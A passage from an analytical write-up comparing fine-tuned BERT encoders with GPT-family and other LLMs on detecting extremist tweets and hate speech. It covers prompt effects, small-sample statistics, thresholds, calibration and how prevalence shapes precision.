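Trained on 12 far-right tweets, BERT had an average F1 of 0.49 on the far-right test set, well below the score for flagging every tweet. It found only 44% of the extremist tweets, and its results varied widely between runs. Its F1 was 0.78 with 24 training tweets and 0.91 with 72. Adding more tweets from the same list did not improve the score, which stayed between 0.86 and 0.90.

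On the far-left set, BERT scored 0.77 with 16 tweets, below that set's baseline of 0.80, and didn't pass the baseline until it had 80 tweets. Its best average was 0.85, with 144 tweets. With 160 it fell to 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so two people training the same model on that many tweets could easily have gotten scores of 0.75 and 0.90. Part of that instability may come from the learning rate of 0.0001, three to ten times the settings that Wang, Qu and Ye tried for RoBERTa, because large updates can make training unstable when there are few examples.

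Dong and colleagues also trained BERT on one keyword set and tested it on the other, and trained it on both together. These are the average F1 scores with the largest training sample of each kind:

| Training tweets | Far-right test set | Far-left test set |
|---|---|---|
| Same keyword set (120 or 160) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Other keyword set (160 or 120) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Both sets (280) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
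| None, flag everything | 0.74 | 0.80 |

When trained only on far-right tweets, BERT never beat the baseline on far-left tweets at any sample size, and its highest score was 0.78. When trained on far-left tweets and tested on far-right ones, it reached 0.77 once, with 144 training tweets, and otherwise scored close to the baseline or below it. Dong and colleagues call this a notable decrease in performance. Measured against the baseline, almost nothing BERT had learned carried over. The far-right list is made of slurs and the far-left list of political vocabulary, so BERT may have learned which words surround a slur in a hateful tweet, which is of little use for judging an argument about antifa.

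Yet training on a mix of the two sets improved scores on both tests, and the larger total doesn't fully explain why. BERT scored 0.89 on the far-left test after training on 140 mixed tweets, against 0.85 after training on 144 far-left tweets. The scores also varied less between runs. Perhaps mixing makes any single keyword a poorer clue, so the model relies more on features that both kinds of extremist tweet share, but Dong and colleagues didn't test that.

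### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under four prompts

Dong and colleagues gave the same 200 test tweets to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k and gpt-4, names that do not identify a dated version. They set the temperature to 0.1. Each prompt asked for an explanation and then, on a new line, a yes or no, all within 400 words. The model therefore wrote its reasons before its verdict, and those reasons influenced which answer was more probable.

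The four prompts build on one another. The first only asks whether the post is extremist. The second adds a one-sentence definition, a post that spreads extreme views which can fuel hate or conflict and harms people and society. The third, the role-playing prompt, keeps that sentence and tells the model to act as a politically neutral expert in eight fields, from criminology to ethics. The fourth replaces the sentence with the elements that the labellers had used. The table gives the errors under the first three prompts:

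| Prompt and model | Far-right: false alarms (of 41) | Far-right: misses (of 59) | Far-right F1 | Far-left: false alarms (of 34) | Far-left: misses (of 66) | Far-left F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, GPT-3.5 | 25 | 0 | 0.825 | 13 | 8 | 0.847 |
| Bare question, GPT-4 | 17 | 3 | 0.848 | 8 | 11 | 0.853 |
| One-sentence definition, GPT-3.5 | 21 | 2 | 0.832 | 13 | 2 | 0.895 |
| One-sentence definition, GPT-4 | 11 | 0 | 0.915 | 0 | 21 | 0.811 |
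| Role-playing, GPT-3.5 | 24 | 1 | 0.823 | 8 | 5 | 0.904 |
| Role-playing, GPT-4 | 10 | 0 | 0.922 | 0 | 20 | 0.821 |

Under the role-playing prompt, GPT-4 made opposite errors on the two sets. In the far-right set, it flagged every extremist tweet and ten harmless ones, giving a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.86. In the far-left set, it flagged no harmless tweets but missed 20 of the 66 extremist ones, giving a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 1.00.

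On the far-left tweets, GPT-4 outperformed flagging everything by more than their F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.80 suggest. F1 for the extremist class doesn't count harmless tweets that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, and GPT-4 flagged none of the 34 harmless tweets. It classified 80 of the 100 tweets correctly, while flagging everything gets 66 right. Macro-F1 is 0.80 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for flagging everything.

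Dong and colleagues conclude that more detailed prompts generally worked better, up to a point. GPT-4's counts on the far-right set fit that conclusion. On the far-left set, however, GPT-4 did best with the bare question. Adding the one-sentence definition cut its false alarms from eight to none but raised its misses from 11 to 21. Adding the expert role then changed its totals by one tweet on each set, which is too little to show that role-playing helps.

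Only the fourth prompt gave the model the labellers' criteria, but it did not consistently improve results. With it, GPT-3.5's false alarms on the far-right set fell from 24 to 12 and its F1 rose to 0.89, but it missed 15 extremist tweets on the far-left set, up from five. GPT-4 missed more extremist tweets on both sets than it had with the role-playing prompt, and raised more false alarms on the far-right set.

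One of the new misses was a tweet that used "ZOG", short for "Zionist Occupied Government", an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and suggested that a US senator had been bought. With the fourth prompt, GPT-4 explained the acronym correctly and noted that it could foster prejudice based on religion, but answered no because the post "does not meet all the criteria". The prompt had joined its categories with "or", so meeting one was enough. With the vaguer definition in the third prompt, GPT-4 answered yes. Dong and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions confused the model.

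### Disagreements with the labellers

Other errors are debatable. In one tweet, a user complained that Democrats take people's guns, demonise the police, ignore riots and shelter illegal immigrants. The researchers had labelled the tweet extremist. GPT-4 agreed under the role-playing prompt, citing sweeping generalisations and loaded language, but under the fourth prompt it answered no, calling the tweet criticism of a party's policies. Someone who thinks of extremism as threats and dehumanisation would probably agree with the second answer.

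Another tweet, from the far-left set, accused someone of racism for assuming that people of colour at a rally belonged to antifa, and mocked supporters of Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 flagged it as derogatory and divisive. GPT-4 called it heated political speech and did not flag it, which counted as a miss. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4 often described implied violence and political hostility as "disagreement" or "controversy".

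GPT-4 tended to over-flag posts with racial language. One tweet commented on how people use two slurs for Black people, and the authors labelled it not extremist. GPT-4 flagged it as extremist because it lacked the context to tell whether the post was part of a discussion of internalised racism.

Dong and colleagues infer that GPT-4 is more sensitive to racial hostility than to political hostility, and so classifies far-right extremism better than far-left extremism. The counts fit the claim about hostility but don't establish the claim about ideology, because the sets differ in their search words and nobody recorded the tweet writers' politics. For example, a far-right post that attacks antifa without using slurs would fall into the far-left set, where GPT-4 missed the most.

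### The best GPT against the best BERT

Dong and colleagues write that BERT's best performance fell short of the LLMs' best on both test sets. Their tables give a different result for the far-right set:

| | Best BERT (average of ten runs) | Best GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Far-right set | 0.928 (280 mixed tweets) | 0.922 (GPT-4, role-playing) |
| Far-left set | 0.895 (196 mixed tweets) | 0.904 (GPT-3.5, role-playing) |

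On the far-right set, BERT is slightly ahead, and its averages with 196, 224 and 252 mixed tweets also exceed GPT-4's best. The discrepancy seems to have gone uncorrected. First author Beidi Dong's George Mason University staff page lists selected publications up to 2026 but not this study. Co-author Ziwei Zhu's publication list, last updated around the start of 2025, still describes it as a preprint.

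The gaps are also small. On the far-right set, BERT's average precision and recall correspond to about eight false alarms and one miss, for a total of nine errors compared with GPT-4's ten. On the far-left set, BERT made about 15 errors, nearly all false alarms, while GPT-3.5 made 13, with eight false alarms and five misses.

Comparing each side's best scores also favors GPT. Dong and colleagues tried two GPT models with four prompts and chose the best combination for each set by its score on the test tweets. GPT-4 did best on one set and GPT-3.5 on the other, but someone screening a mixed stream of posts could not know in advance which model to use for each post. GPT-4 with the role-playing prompt made 30 errors on the 200 tweets, the fewest of any single combination of GPT model and prompt. BERT trained on 280 mixed tweets made about 25 on average. BERT's best score was also chosen from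 test results, but those were averages over ten runs, so luck had less influence.

BERT also had an advantage, because its training tweets came from the same day and the same searches as the test tweets. It used 342 labelled tweets, including those for validation, while GPT-4 used none. With only 28 mixed training tweets, BERT scored 0.84 on the far-right set and 0.78 on the far-left set, and it needed about 200 to overtake GPT-4 on the far-right set. For a team with no labelled tweets, GPT-4's ability to work without them is a better reason to use it than the claim that it beat BERT.

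### What 100 tweets can show

The ± figures that Dong and colleagues give for BERT measure how much its score changes when they retrain it. They leave out the variation that would come from testing on a different 100 tweets, which affects GPT-4's scores just as much. GPT-4 was right on 90 of the 100 far-right tweets, so the usual 95% interval for its accuracy on all tweets of this kind is 83% to 94%.

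Small samples make perfect scores look particularly impressive. GPT-4 raised no false alarms on the 34 harmless far-left tweets. Suppose that it actually flags a share p of such tweets. The chance that it would pass 34 in a row without flagging any is

(1 − p)³⁴

If the true false-alarm rate were 8.4%, a test on 34 harmless tweets would produce no false alarms about one time in 20 (p = 1 − 0.05^(1/34) = 0.084). The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, gives a similar estimate of 3/34, or about 9%. The precision of 1.00 is therefore compatible with one false alarm in every 11 or 12 harmless tweets, a rate that would swamp moderators on a platform where nearly every post is harmless. By the same calculation, GPT-4's perfect recall on 59 far-right tweets is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5%.

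The recall of 0.70 on the far-left set is also imprecise, because it is based on 46 of 66 tweets found, which is consistent with a true recall between 58% and 79%.

Because the models judged the same tweets, a paired test can be more informative than two separate confidence intervals. *ProBel* checks its main improvements with a paired test called the exact McNemar test, which considers only the texts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If the classifiers are equally good, each of those texts is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

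Dong and colleagues report no such test, and their tables don't show which tweets each model got wrong, but the error totals limit how strong the evidence could be. On the far-right set, BERT made about nine errors and GPT-4 ten, so the number of tweets only BERT got wrong and the number only GPT-4 got wrong differ by one. An odd number of fair coin tosses always splits at least that unevenly. On the far-left set the difference is about two. The most uneven split possible is then two to zero, and two fair coin tosses land the same way half the time. Neither result is evidence that one kind of model is better.

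The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the far-left set is much less likely to be due to chance. With the role-playing prompt, GPT-4 missed 20 extremist tweets and GPT-3.5 missed five. If the two models missed none of the same tweets, the split would be 20 to five, and any overlap would make it more lopsided. If both were equally likely to miss a tweet, a split at least as uneven as 20 to five, in either direction, would occur about 0.4% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore less likely to flag these tweets under that prompt. It is less certain which model made fewer errors overall, because GPT-3.5 raised eight false alarms and GPT-4 raised none.

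### Sorting extremist tweets by type

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which of the five elements each extremist tweet contained, using 70 such tweets from each set. They trained BERT on 71 far-right tweets, 108 far-left tweets, or both together, with one yes-or-no output per element. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the definitions and the expert role, and told them the tweet was extremist.

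For threats and for glorification of violence, BERT's precision, recall and F1 were all zero. GPT-4 found some of each:

| Element | Tweets containing it (of 140) | Found by BERT | Found by GPT-3.5 (false alarms) | Found by GPT-4 (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or incitement | 6 | 0 | 5 (22) | 4 (1) |
| Glorification of violence | 14 | 0 | 7 (26) | 10 (4) |

BERT failed because very few of its training tweets contained either element. A model that cannot yet tell threats from other tweets minimizes its average cross-entropy loss by giving every tweet the same score, equal to the share of threats in the training data. If that share was about 4%, as in the test sets, the score would be 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.5, so the model would never flag a tweet. GPT-4 was used zero-shot, so this shortage did not affect it.

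GPT-4's advantage here is large, but it rests on only six threats. GPT-4 found four of them, which is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 22% to 96%. GPT-3.5 found five but also flagged 22 tweets that contained no threat, so it would be a poor source of alerts for a moderator.

On the two common elements, hostility and misinformation, BERT scored well but did little or no better than flagging every tweet would. Hostility appeared in 133 of the 140 tweets, and flagging them all would give the same F1 scores as BERT's, 0.99 on the far-right set and 0.96 on the far-left set. For misinformation on the far-left set, BERT scored 0.76, again the same as flagging everything, and GPT-4 scored 0.87. On the far-right set, BERT scored 0.89 and GPT-4 scored 0.77, missing 18 of the 54 tweets that the labellers thought contained fabrications. Flagging everything there gives 0.87, so BERT had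 learned little beyond the fact that misinformation was common.

No tweet in the data carried the fifth label, support for or recruitment to an extremist group. Dong and colleagues left this label out of BERT's test because BERT had no examples to learn from. GPT-4 still assigned it to 15 of the 140 tweets and GPT-3.5 to 36, all of them false positives according to the labellers. With no real recruitment posts in the sample, the test could not measure whether either GPT model would recognise one.

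## Catching more harmful posts versus raising fewer false alarms

GPT-4 made opposite errors on Dong and colleagues' two keyword sets. A user who wanted a different balance between missed posts and false alarms could only reword the prompt and test it again, whereas the user of a fine-tuned encoder can adjust its classification threshold.

### Moving an encoder's threshold

Suppose an encoder scores ten invented posts, five of them harmful:

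| Score | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags two of the five harmful posts and no harmless ones, so its precision is 100% and its recall 40%. At 0.5 it flags four harmful posts and two harmless ones, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. At 0.3 it flags all five harmful posts and three harmless ones, which raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 63%.

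Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, because every post above the old threshold is also above the new one. Precision usually falls, since harmless posts are more common among the lower scores, but it can sometimes rise. In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 flags one more post, which is harmful, and raises precision from 67% to 75%.

A precision-recall curve plots a detector's results at every threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. An encoder that scored posts at random would have precision close to the prevalence (the share of harmful posts among all posts checked) at every level of recall. If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first is the better choice at any level of recall. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much recall the user needs.

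Average precision condenses the curve into one number. Go down the list from the highest score, note the precision each time a harmful post appears, and take the mean:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6 + 5/8) / 5 = 0.81

### The German newspaper test

In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on 1,592 reader comments from German online newspapers. Annotators had labelled 329 of these as hate speech, under a broad definition that included insults and vulgar language as well as attacks on groups. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o received this definition in its prompt, with zero, one or four examples. Perspective used its own categories, and the researchers flagged comments by their highest category score, using thresholds of 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8. They also ran OpenAI's Moderation API, a ready-made filter for harmful content. The baseline was a German BERT that a team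 including several of the same researchers had fine-tuned on comments from the same collection.

The table gives averages over three runs for every detector except BERT. Where the paper reports only rates, the counts follow from them.

| Detector | Found (of 329) | Missed | False alarms (of 1,263) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 6 | 323 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
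| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 91 | 238 | about 64 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.38 | 154 | 175 | 187 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Moderation API | 231 | 98 | 383 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 225 | 104 | 207 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 253 | 76 | 290 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 228 | 101 | 219 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, threshold 0.523 | 280 | 49 | 577 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

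The three Perspective rows are points on one precision-recall curve. The highest threshold gives the best precision in the table but is useless, because Perspective flagged only seven comments at that setting. GPT-4o without examples has both higher precision and higher recall than Perspective at a threshold of 0.38.

GPT-4o and BERT are harder to rank. BERT missed 49 hateful comments and GPT-4o without examples missed 104, but BERT raised 577 false alarms to GPT-4o's 207. BERT therefore caught 55 more hateful comments and raised nearly seven extra false alarms for each one. It flagged more than half of all the comments.

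Weber and colleagues rank the detectors by a combined score, the mean of F2 and a correlation between verdicts and labels that they rescale to run from 0 to 1. F2 is a relative of F1 that favours recall:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

The combined score's denominator weighs a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. GPT-4o with one example scored 0.71 and BERT 0.65. BERT's threshold of 0.523 maximised this score, which helps to explain why the model flags so many posts. Weber and colleagues report no other threshold for BERT, so its precision at GPT-4o's recall is unknown and could be higher or lower than GPT-4o's.

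Some of the false alarms may have been hateful comments mislabeled as harmless. Weber and colleagues had three annotators independently relabel the 313 comments whose labels differed from the majority verdict of three GPT-4o runs. The annotators changed 201 labels, 137 of them from harmless to hateful. Against the revised labels, GPT-4o with four examples missed 25 hateful comments and raised 279 false alarms in its first run. BERT, with its threshold moved to 0.557, missed 58 and raised 415.

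After relabelling, GPT-4o does better on both kinds of error, but the procedure favoured it. Nobody rechecked the comments on which GPT-4o and the original label agreed, so any mistakes they shared stayed in the data, while each changed label turned one of GPT-4o's apparent errors into a correct answer. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. A fairer check would also have rechecked the comments on which BERT and the original label disagreed.

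### Getting a score from an LLM

GPT-4o has three rows in the table only because Weber and colleagues wrote three prompts. Each prompt that asks for a yes or no gives a single balance between harmful posts caught and false alarms, because the user can't adjust the threshold between the two answers. Researchers have tried several ways to recreate something like a threshold.

The most direct way to get a score from GPT-4 is to read its token probabilities. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, the 0.7 can serve as the score, and a moderator can set a threshold of 0.6 or 0.9. This works only when the provider reveals the probabilities or users run the model on their own computers.

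Another way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is, so that "Yes, 80%" becomes 0.8 and "No, 80%" becomes 0.2. The model can also rate the text on a scale. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* had GPT-4o rate comments from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic) and flagged those rated 4 or higher. A five-point scale allows only a few thresholds.

Users can also give the model the same post several times, with different examples or wording, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Five runs allow only six possible scores and cost five times as much as one run.

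Finally, users can reword the prompt, for example by telling the model to flag only clear cases. This shifts the balance between recall and precision, but nobody knows in advance how far or in which direction. In the German test, adding one example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's recall from 0.68 to 0.77 and lowered its precision, and adding three more undid most of the change.

A score can be useful in two different ways. One is ranking, where harmful posts should get higher scores than harmless ones, and correct verdicts should get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other is calibration, which asks whether the model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual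 measure sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

A model that assigns 75% confidence to every verdict and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of only 0.05. Its confidence is still useless for setting a threshold or finding its mistakes, because it is the same for every verdict.

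### Implicit hate and confidence that hardly varies

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested LLMs' classifications and confidence on implicit hate, which conveys hatred without slurs or open threats. They used 1,200 statements from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from SBIC, which draws on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and 260 from the machine-generated ToxiGen. Half of each set was hateful, and the researchers had removed every statement containing profanity. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. The test was few-shot, with six labelled examples in each prompt.

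The table shows precision and recall on Latent Hatred for two of five prompt formats, each a different way of asking the same question. One format had the model answer yes or no, and the other had it fill in "hateful" or "neutral" in a sentence.

| | Yes or no: precision | Yes or no: recall | Fill in: precision | Fill in: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
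| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

LLaMA-2 and Mixtral flagged too many harmless statements. With the fill-in prompt, Mixtral flagged nearly all 600 of them, so it did no better than a program that flags everything. GPT-3.5 flagged slightly too little, and it missed more than a third of the hateful statements when asked for a yes or no.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mentions of certain groups and topics. Their example is a headline about vandals who had targeted the Maryland home of Black women, which reports a crime without endorsing it. The models over-flagged much less on ToxiGen, where the harmless statements were blander. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on comparing whole datasets, not on changing the group or topic in a statement and testing it again.

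Whether a model was over-sensitive also depended on the prompt and the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues gave Mixtral the options "A: Yes" and "B: No", it flagged every statement in SBIC. With the same prompt format, it found only 16% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and raised no false alarms.

The researchers derived confidence from the models' own statements, from agreement across repeated runs and from token probabilities. For GPT-3.5, the results were:

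| Source of confidence | Latent Hatred: AUROC | Latent Hatred: calibration error | ToxiGen: AUROC | ToxiGen: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.58 | 0.054 | 0.79 | 0.144 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.58 | 0.170 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.151 | 0.96 | 0.045 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error on Latent Hatred and the highest on ToxiGen, because each method's confidence scores barely changed between easy and hard data. GPT-3.5 was right on about 70% of Latent Hatred and 97% of ToxiGen. Its stated confidence was moderate on both, which was close to its accuracy on Latent Hatred. Agreement and token probabilities were mostly above 0.9, which was close to its accuracy on ToxiGen. Mixtral's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on all three datasets, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing correct verdicts from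 wrong ones.

Clustered scores also make it hard to set a useful threshold. If a model always states a confidence between 70% and 80%, its scores fall into two groups, 0.2 to 0.3 for "no" and 0.7 to 0.8 for "yes", and any threshold between them gives the same verdicts as a plain yes or no. The prompt may have contributed to the clustering, because its six examples gave confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, and LLaMA-2 mostly stated confidences between 70% and 80%.

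Later models over-flag less, but they still do it. *Probing Association Biases* tested eleven LLMs on harmless news comments. Commercial models had lower false-alarm rates than openly available ones, and larger models had lower rates than smaller ones of the same kind. Every model flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive words. Even so, about half of the comments GPT-4o wrongly flagged on three datasets contained no offensive words, both when it answered yes or no and when it gave a rating. Comments without offensive words are far more common, so even a low false-alarm rate among them produces many errors.

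The evidence on models' stated confidence is mixed. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models, among them GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, rate texts from 0 to 100 and state how likely each rating was to fall close to the human one. Across 14 measures such as politeness and offensiveness, GPT-5-mini's ratings followed the human ranking better than GPT-5-nano's, but its calibration error was larger (0.47 against 0.34). On hate speech, GPT-5-nano's error was 0.66. A BERT model trained on GPT-5-nano's ratings and confidences reduced it to 0.47, which is still poor. Rating a text within a few points of a human on a 100-point scale is harder than answering yes or no, so these errors probably overstate the problem for yes-or-no flagging.

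Miscalibrated confidence can be partly corrected. Platt scaling, for example, uses labelled texts to fit a curve that adjusts a model's stated confidence to match its observed accuracy. Wang, Deng and Yang found that this and a similar method cut calibration errors of more than 0.4 to around 0.03. However, the corrected values bunched around the model's average accuracy, so they were little help in identifying which verdicts to doubt. The correction also required 1,000 labelled texts per task, which is enough to fine-tune an encoder instead.

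Newer models seem better at giving correct verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones, at least on clear-cut texts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four LLMs in September 2026 on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short sentences that covers known difficulties such as negation and quoted abuse. Stated confidence separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.93 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.90 for DeepSeek Flash, but only 0.78 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax gave 84% of its errors a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a moderator who rechecked only its low-confidence verdicts would have missed most of them. HateCheck is easier than Latent Hatred, and all four models classified more than 95% of it correctly when hateful and harmless sentences were weighted equally. The gain over GPT-3.5's AUROC of 0.58 therefore reflects the test as well as the models.

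Rounding is a smaller obstacle. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers reasoning and knowledge questions, found that models tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, as people do. Reasoning models rounded less, and 61% of their values were multiples of 5. Confidence rose with accuracy but changed too little with difficulty. At the easiest level of one test, models' stated confidence averaged 80.5%, but they were right 92% of the time.

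### Zero-shot models lean different ways

Over-flagging is not a general trait of LLMs. Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, gave GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the same short prompt and 5,080 YouTube comments, mostly in English, from four videos that had attracted abuse. Two reviewers had labelled 1,334 of the comments harmful. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, tested the same three models and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, of which 2,300 were toxic. No prompt in this table contained labelled examples or background on the video:

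| | YouTube: precision | YouTube: recall | YouTube: false-alarm rate | Balkan: precision | Balkan: recall | Balkan: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | – | – | 0.82 | 0.65 | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 3.8% | 0.94 | 0.58 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.88 | 9.5% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 9.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.72 | 2.2% | 0.94 | 0.52 | 3.8% |

On the YouTube comments, Gemini missed 167 harmful comments and raised 354 false alarms, while Claude missed 373 and raised 83. GPT-4.1 fell between them with 212 misses and 143 false alarms. On the Balkan comments, Gemini again caught the most harmful comments and raised the most false alarms, and Claude again caught the fewest and raised the fewest. Each model's balance between misses and false alarms seems to carry over from one dataset to another.

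GPT-4.1 flagged almost the same share of harmless comments in both tests, but the share of harmful comments it missed rose from 16% to 42%. Language may explain some of that increase. The labelling may too, because the two researchers who labelled the Balkan comments had seen the videos, which the models were not given.

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic tested the second explanation by adding a short description of the video to the prompt, and every model found more toxic comments. All four had missed a comment asking why people had elected a sick person, but flagged it when the prompt explained that the video showed a politician struggling through an interview. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.58 to 0.69 while its precision stayed at 0.94. It found 254 more toxic comments with only 19 more false alarms, so the effect was different from lowering a threshold. For GPT-3.5, the description worked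 more like a lower threshold, raising recall from 0.65 to 0.79 but also raising the false-alarm rate from 15% to 21%.

Neither study included a fine-tuned encoder. Muminovic compares the LLMs' scores with a published macro-F1 of 0.67 for BERT on HateXplain, but warns that the datasets differ. The gap therefore doesn't show which model would do better on the YouTube comments. The measures also differ, because the 0.86 reported as GPT-4.1's macro-F1 equals its F1 for harmful comments alone. The usual formula would give a macro-F1 of about 0.91.

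### Precision when harmful posts are rare

About half of the Balkan comments were toxic, because the researchers had favoured videos with visible controversy. To estimate GPT-4.1's precision on an ordinary stream of posts, let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. Out of all posts, a share πR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first as a share of both:

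precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For GPT-4.1 on the Balkan comments, π = 0.511, R = 0.582 and F = 0.039, which gives the reported 0.94. Now suppose that only 1 post in 100 is harmful and that R and F stay the same:

precision = (0.01 × 0.582) / (0.01 × 0.582 + 0.99 × 0.039) = 0.13

If 100 of 10,000 posts were harmful, GPT-4.1 would find 58 of them and flag about 387 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Seven of every eight flags would be wrong, although the model's precision in the test was 0.94. For half its flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.9% to about 0.6%.

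When harmful posts are rare, differences in the false-alarm rate matter more than differences in recall. If 1 in 100 comments were harmful, precision calculated from the YouTube figures would be about 25% for Claude, 18% for GPT-4.1 and 9% for Gemini. Claude's precision would be almost three times Gemini's, whereas in the test the two were closer, at 0.92 and 0.77.

The assumption that F stays constant is rough. Harmless comments under a controversial video are probably angrier than average, and a detector might flag a smaller share of harmless comments elsewhere. Real data nonetheless suggest that precision drops severely. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average 0.7% were hateful, and the share was below 2% in every language and country.

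Mean average precision across all models, languages and countries was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on datasets that researchers had assembled for hate speech detection, and 9% on the random tweets. Trained classifiers beat the two zero-shot LLMs tested, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, in almost every comparison. On random English tweets, Perspective scored 10%, the best openly available trained model 9%, Llama 4.6% and Aya 3.5%. But both LLMs had only 8 billion parameters, so these results don't establish how GPT-4 or its successors would have done.

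Much of the lost precision came from insults and swearing. Tweets containing them were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and many received some of the classifiers' highest scores. Flagging the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries, but catching more than 80% would mean flagging at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million English ones on that day.

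### Which error costs more

If a score is well calibrated, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of pM and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, so flagging is better when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and in the reverse case it is 0.9.

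Prevalence also matters here because a score is calibrated only for a particular mix of posts. If the encoder learned from data in which half the posts were harmful, its score of 0.87 for the Norlander post means the odds that the post is harmful are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7 to 1. On a platform where 1 post in 100 is harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of 99 to about 0.07 to 1, a probability of 6%. Someone who set a threshold of 0.1 for that platform should therefore leave the post alone, although its raw score is far above the threshold.

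Misses matter more than false alarms for the German newspapers in Weber and colleagues' test. Their moderators read every comment anyway, so a false alarm adds little work, while an undetected hateful comment may stay on the page. The moderators who labelled the data asked above all for few misses, so the researchers preferred F2 to F1. By that standard, the BERT baseline's 577 false alarms were acceptable, at least until GPT-4o with one example found 95% of the hateful comments on the revised labels. Misses can also be especially harmful when abuse accumulates against one person. In Muminovic's test, GPT-4.1 failed to flag a comment that told a video's creator "every time I see you in the hospital I smile".

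False alarms do more harm when a platform deletes flagged posts without human review. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues judge public detectors too error-prone for automatic deletion, partly because they would remove posts that quote hateful language to object to it. If 1% of posts were harmful, automatic deletion by GPT-4.1 at the Balkan error rates would remove nearly seven harmless posts for each harmful one.

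False alarms also distort research that counts flags to estimate how much hatred circulates, a use that Wang and Song describe as increasingly common for LLMs. At the same rates, GPT-4.1 would flag 4.4% of posts when only 1% were harmful. A researcher who knows R and F can correct the count:

π = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

When harmful posts are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the estimate were half a percentage point too low, the corrected prevalence would be about 1.9% instead of 1%, and if it were half a point too high, the corrected prevalence would be less than 0.1%.

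## Whose definition of harm the classifier applies

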